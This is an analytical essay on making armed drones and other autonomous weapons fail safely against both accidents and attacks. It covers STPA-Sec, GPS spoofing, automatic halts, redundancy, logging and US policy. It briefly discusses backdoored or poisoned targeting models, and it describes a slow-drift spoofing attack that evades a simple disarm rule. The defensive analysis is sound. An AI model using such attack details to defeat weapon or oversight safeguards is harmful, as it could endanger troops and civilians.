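A government may never learn whether a rival told the truth about a malfunction. Engineers can still make the next incident less harmful, because many designs that stop a faulty drone from killing friendly troops also work on a sabotaged one. They can do most of this work before there is an incident to attribute.

### Starting from the losses

Safety engineers usually study accidents, security engineers study attacks, and the two groups seldom work together. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed a method for both accidents and attacks, STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security). The method starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and considers possible attackers only near the end.

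1. List the unacceptable losses.
2. List the dangerous states of the system that could lead to them.
3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, with the commands going out and the feedback coming back.
4. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
5. Work out how each of these could happen, whether by accident or on purpose.

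The older safety method, STPA, has the same steps but leaves out deliberate acts in the last one.

A command can be unsafe even when nothing has broken. Perrow gives the example of an American soldier in Afghanistan who entered a target's coordinates into a handheld device, saw a low-battery warning and changed the battery. The device restarted with the soldier's own position in place of the target's, and the air strike hit the soldier's platoon.

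Suppose engineers apply the method to an armed drone that loses its satellite navigation signal on the way to a target. The loss they want to prevent is an attack on friendly troops or civilians. The dangerous state is that the drone is armed and its estimate of its position is wrong.

| Type of unsafe command | Example on this drone |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | The drone attacks while its estimate is 300 metres out |
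| Withheld when needed | The drone never disarms after losing its position |
| Given at the wrong time | The drone disarms only after it has flown over friendly troops |
| Continued too long | The drone keeps flying towards the target on an old estimate |

A good rule is to disarm the drone unless its satellite position agrees with a separate estimate from its motion sensors. This is better than disarming it only when it loses the satellite signal. The simpler rule works equally well for a broken receiver, a friendly jammer and an enemy one, but it fails against spoofing, because a spoofed drone still receives a strong signal. Suppose the error in the motion-sensor estimate grows by 20 metres a minute, and an attack is unsafe once the error exceeds 100 metres. The drone can then fly without a trustworthy signal for five minutes before it has to disarm. Engineers can set this limit without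 knowing how likely jamming is.

Designers still have to consider what a clever enemy would try. Many drones use the satellite signal to correct their motion sensors. A spoofer who shifts the false position by less than 20 metres a minute could therefore make the satellite and motion-sensor estimates drift together, so the drone needs a motion estimate that the satellite signal can't reset. It also needs somewhere safe to go, since a drone that flies home by satellite could land at an enemy base. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 drone this way in 2011, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

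STPA-Sec gives analysts little help in thinking up deliberate scenarios like the slow spoofing attack, which depend on the attacker's aims and abilities, and no one can prove that a list of scenarios is complete. But the rule the method gives engineers, to disarm the drone whenever the two estimates disagree, also covers some causes they never listed.

### Perrow on modular software

Perrow argued in 2008 that the way software is put together exposes infrastructure such as power plants and banks to attack more than faulty code does. Faulty code is widespread, but most of it does nothing until something triggers it, and the harm it then does depends on which other parts of the system it can affect. In an *integrated* design, a fault in one part can affect almost any other. In a *modular* design, the parts within a module depend heavily on each other, but the modules are largely independent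 and connect only through narrow interfaces.

If engineers divide a thousand parts into 20 modules of 50, with one interface between each pair of modules, they have 24,690 connections to check, about 5 per cent of the 499,500 possible pairs of parts. In the 2011 version of the paper, Perrow added that engineers can test modules separately, and that an intruder who breaks into one can't easily reach the core of the system. He accepted that integrated software is often cheaper and faster to build.

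His evidence on accidents is fairly good. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' decentralised medical records system kept working for more than 40,000 veterans displaced by Hurricane Katrina. Managers later centralised it, and in August 2007 a single failure took down 17 medical facilities for a day.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. Perrow relied on research by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who found that a change to one part of an open-source program affected fewer other parts than in comparable commercial software. They did not measure how far intruders could get. Perrow also cited a hacking contest in March 2008 that involved three computers. The Linux computer, the most modular, survived. But the Mac was hacked in two minutes and the Windows Vista computer lasted a day, although Perrow considered Apple's software more modular than Microsoft's.

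Systems such as Maven and Delta are useful because they combine many sources, so armed forces can't simply keep their software separate. Separation can also lead to deaths. Before the Minab strike, an analyst noted that the target was a school, but the note stayed in a tool with no link to the official database. A good interface would let such a correction through while stopping a fault in a map display from changing a target's coordinates.

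### Slack and delay

Extra time lets people notice a mistake, as it did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. It also defeats some attacks that depend on a hasty reaction. For example, a false radar track that lasts ten seconds will disappear before a twenty-second check ends.

Air defence crews seldom have time for a check before firing. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second and appears on radar 25 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, so a twenty-second check uses up a fifth of the time available to shoot it down. An enemy who knows about the check can fire many missiles at once to overwhelm it. But a ten-minute delay before a strike on a building does very little harm, and a planner could use it to look at a recent photograph. Militaries should therefore set delays according to the target, not impose one rule on every weapon.

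### Automatic halts

Designers can make a weapon stop automatically when it leaves a set area, fires a set number of times or gets conflicting readings. It then stops at machine speed, without waiting for an operator who may be tired or for a diagnosis of the cause. The main drawback is that an enemy may learn to trigger the stop. For example, if a drone disarms itself whenever its position is in doubt, anyone with a good enough jammer can make it do so.

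Stopping can also be dangerous. Perrow describes how the Ariane 5 rocket blew up in 1996 after a safety device detected an error and shut down the navigation system. That would have been the right response on the launch pad, but the rocket was already in the air. A Mars orbiter had been working for more than nine years when faulty new software stopped its solar panels from turning. Its safe mode then happened to leave its radiators pointing at the sun, and the battery overheated and failed. Designers of military systems have to choose a safe state for each stage of a mission, which adds software and testing.

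### Human authority to stop

According to Scharre, the damage an autonomous system can do depends on the hazard of its task and on how long a person takes to correct it. For a group of weapons with the same flaw, a rough formula for the number of wrongful attacks is

*D* = *N* × *r* × *T*

where *N* is the number of weapons, *r* is how often each one attacks and *T* is the time until somebody stops them. If ten drones each attack once every two minutes and the operator needs six minutes to stop them, they make 30 attacks. If each drone has to wait for approval after every attack, they make at most ten before a person can intervene.

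As the Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns showed, the operator also needs information that doesn't come from the failing system, and enough time to use it.

An enemy can also jam the order to stop. Engineers can design the weapon to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, but then jamming disables it. That is usually the better way to fail for a weapon operating near friendly troops or civilians, but it may not be for one defending a ship against missiles. The stop order needs strong authentication, or an enemy could forge it and stop every weapon in the fleet.

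### Independent sensors

A second sensor can reveal that the first has broken or that someone is deceiving it, provided the same problem doesn't affect both. Two receivers that use the same satellite signals protect against a broken receiver but not against spoofing. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map is a better check on a satellite receiver, because a spoofer would have to fool both consistently, but the camera works badly in fog, at night or over the sea.

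Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, but two spoofed receivers would outvote an accurate camera. Extra sensors also add weight, power use and cost, which matters a lot for a cheap drone that an army buys by the thousand.

### Different models in parallel

Militaries can also require two different models to agree before a weapon attacks. Suppose each model mistakes 1 per cent of friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and a tenth of these errors have a shared cause. By the formula for common-mode failures, both models would misidentify the same friendly vehicle in about 0.11 per cent of cases, roughly a ninth of the error rate of one model. A backdoor in only one model would also not be enough to cause an attack, though an altered scene might fool both.

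Requiring both models to agree also makes the weapon miss more real targets. If each model recognises 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 81 per cent, so the weapon misses 19 per cent instead of 10. The drone needs more computing power, and testers have to check two models.

In NSPM-11, the White House criticised dependence on single vendors and ordered agencies to buy models from several. But it also ordered them to set up shared exchanges of data and models for common missions. These could save time and spread repairs quickly, though they also make it easier for one flawed or poisoned model to reach many agencies.

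### How backups cause accidents

Sagan's argument about guards at nuclear facilities also applies to equipment, because redundancy can itself cause accidents. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a drone carries *n* navigation units and needs only one of them to work. Each fails on a share *q* of flights, and each also has a small chance *e* of disabling the others, for example through a short circuit. The chance of losing all navigation is roughly

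*qⁿ* + *ne*

With *q* = 10 per cent and *e* = 0.5 per cent, this is 10.5 per cent with one unit, 2 per cent with two and 1.6 per cent with three. With four it rises back to 2 per cent, because the fourth unit causes more failures than it prevents. An enemy might also get in through any added unit.

People can fail as backups because each relies on the others. In April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi. The wingman, who should have checked, reported only that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation. Controllers on a radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not intervene.

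Even a backup that works can do harm. In February 2007 the computer that calculated the Dow Jones share average froze for an hour while prices were falling. Technicians switched to a backup, which showed the average 200 points lower, and traders who thought the market had dropped that far in a minute panicked. Backups are still worth having, since two units were far safer than one in the example, but designers should test what a backup does to the rest of the system when it takes over.

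### Tamper-evident records

Engineers can use a hash-linked log to find and fix a fault before it causes another accident, though the log won't stop an attack in progress. Intruders may also be less willing to attack if they can't erase the evidence unnoticed. Logging barely slows the weapon if it doesn't have to wait for each record to reach base. But regular transmissions can reveal a drone's position. The drone should also encrypt the log, because an enemy who captures it may learn how the targeting model works.

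### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already defines failure to include both accidents and attacks. Like most of the measures above, it aims to reduce the consequences of failures as well as their probability.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Design | The weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator. It has protection against tampering and clear controls for switching functions off |
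| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and analysis of unexpected behaviour |
| Approval | Three senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding |
| Service | Monitoring for changes that call for more tests, and checks that software changes have not weakened critical safety features |

The directive also calls for technology that personnel can audit, but does not specifically require tamper-evident logs or two different models in parallel.

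Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit this description, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the best-documented fratricides. These systems must still pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

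Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had been required to go through it by March 2019, and that the Pentagon would not say which weapons it had reviewed since.

NSPM-11 requires an update and an annual review of the 2023 directive. There is still no news of the update. Senator Ruben Gallego has warned against any revision that shortens testing, weakens safeguards or limits human judgement. CSIS wants the update to treat AI targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring much more of the kill chain under the testing rules. A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the 2023 directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment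 over the use of force".

### The case for speed

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to fix a procurement system that can't keep pace with technology. Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

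Hegseth argued that Ukraine shows the need for a system that can adapt, not for one type of drone. A team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command and bringing troops, engineers and entrepreneurs together to improve equipment quickly (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it doesn't.

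The military case for speed is strong, and it rests partly on safety. Another six months of testing against last year's jammers may leave troops with a drone that this year's jammers can send off course. In 1991 the software patch that could have prevented the deaths at Dhahran arrived a day too late. Troops who try out equipment early can also report a confusing display while it is still cheap to change. Ding found that the slower method of procurement prevented this.

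Fast updates can also spread a new fault, as CrowdStrike's did. A sensible compromise is to send each update to a few machines first. Suppose an army with 400 drones tries an update on 20 of them, for one flight each. If the update causes a failure on 10 per cent of flights, the army has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one failure before the other 380 drones receive it. If the update causes a failure on only 1 per cent of flights, the chance is 18 per cent. The trial would probably miss a backdoor, because the trigger is unlikely to appear in 20 flights. The trial would take perhaps a day, and most units could wait that long, but not one whose drones are all failing against a new jammer.

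### Why governments still need to know the cause

Engineers can often leave open who caused a failure, but a government can't for long. A receiver with a known fault will probably fail at a similar rate next month, but an enemy whose spoofing only made a drone disarm and land may look for a way around the safeguard, or use the transmitter against an airliner. A government that doesn't know it was attacked also can't protest, retaliate or warn its allies.

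Safe designs might make attacks easier to miss. If a drone lands harmlessly after an attack, its unit may record a lost signal and send up another drone. But a safe halt can also expose an attack, as the second shutdown at Petro Rabigh did. Armed forces that install automatic halts should therefore investigate at least a sample of the halts that occur, including those that do no damage.
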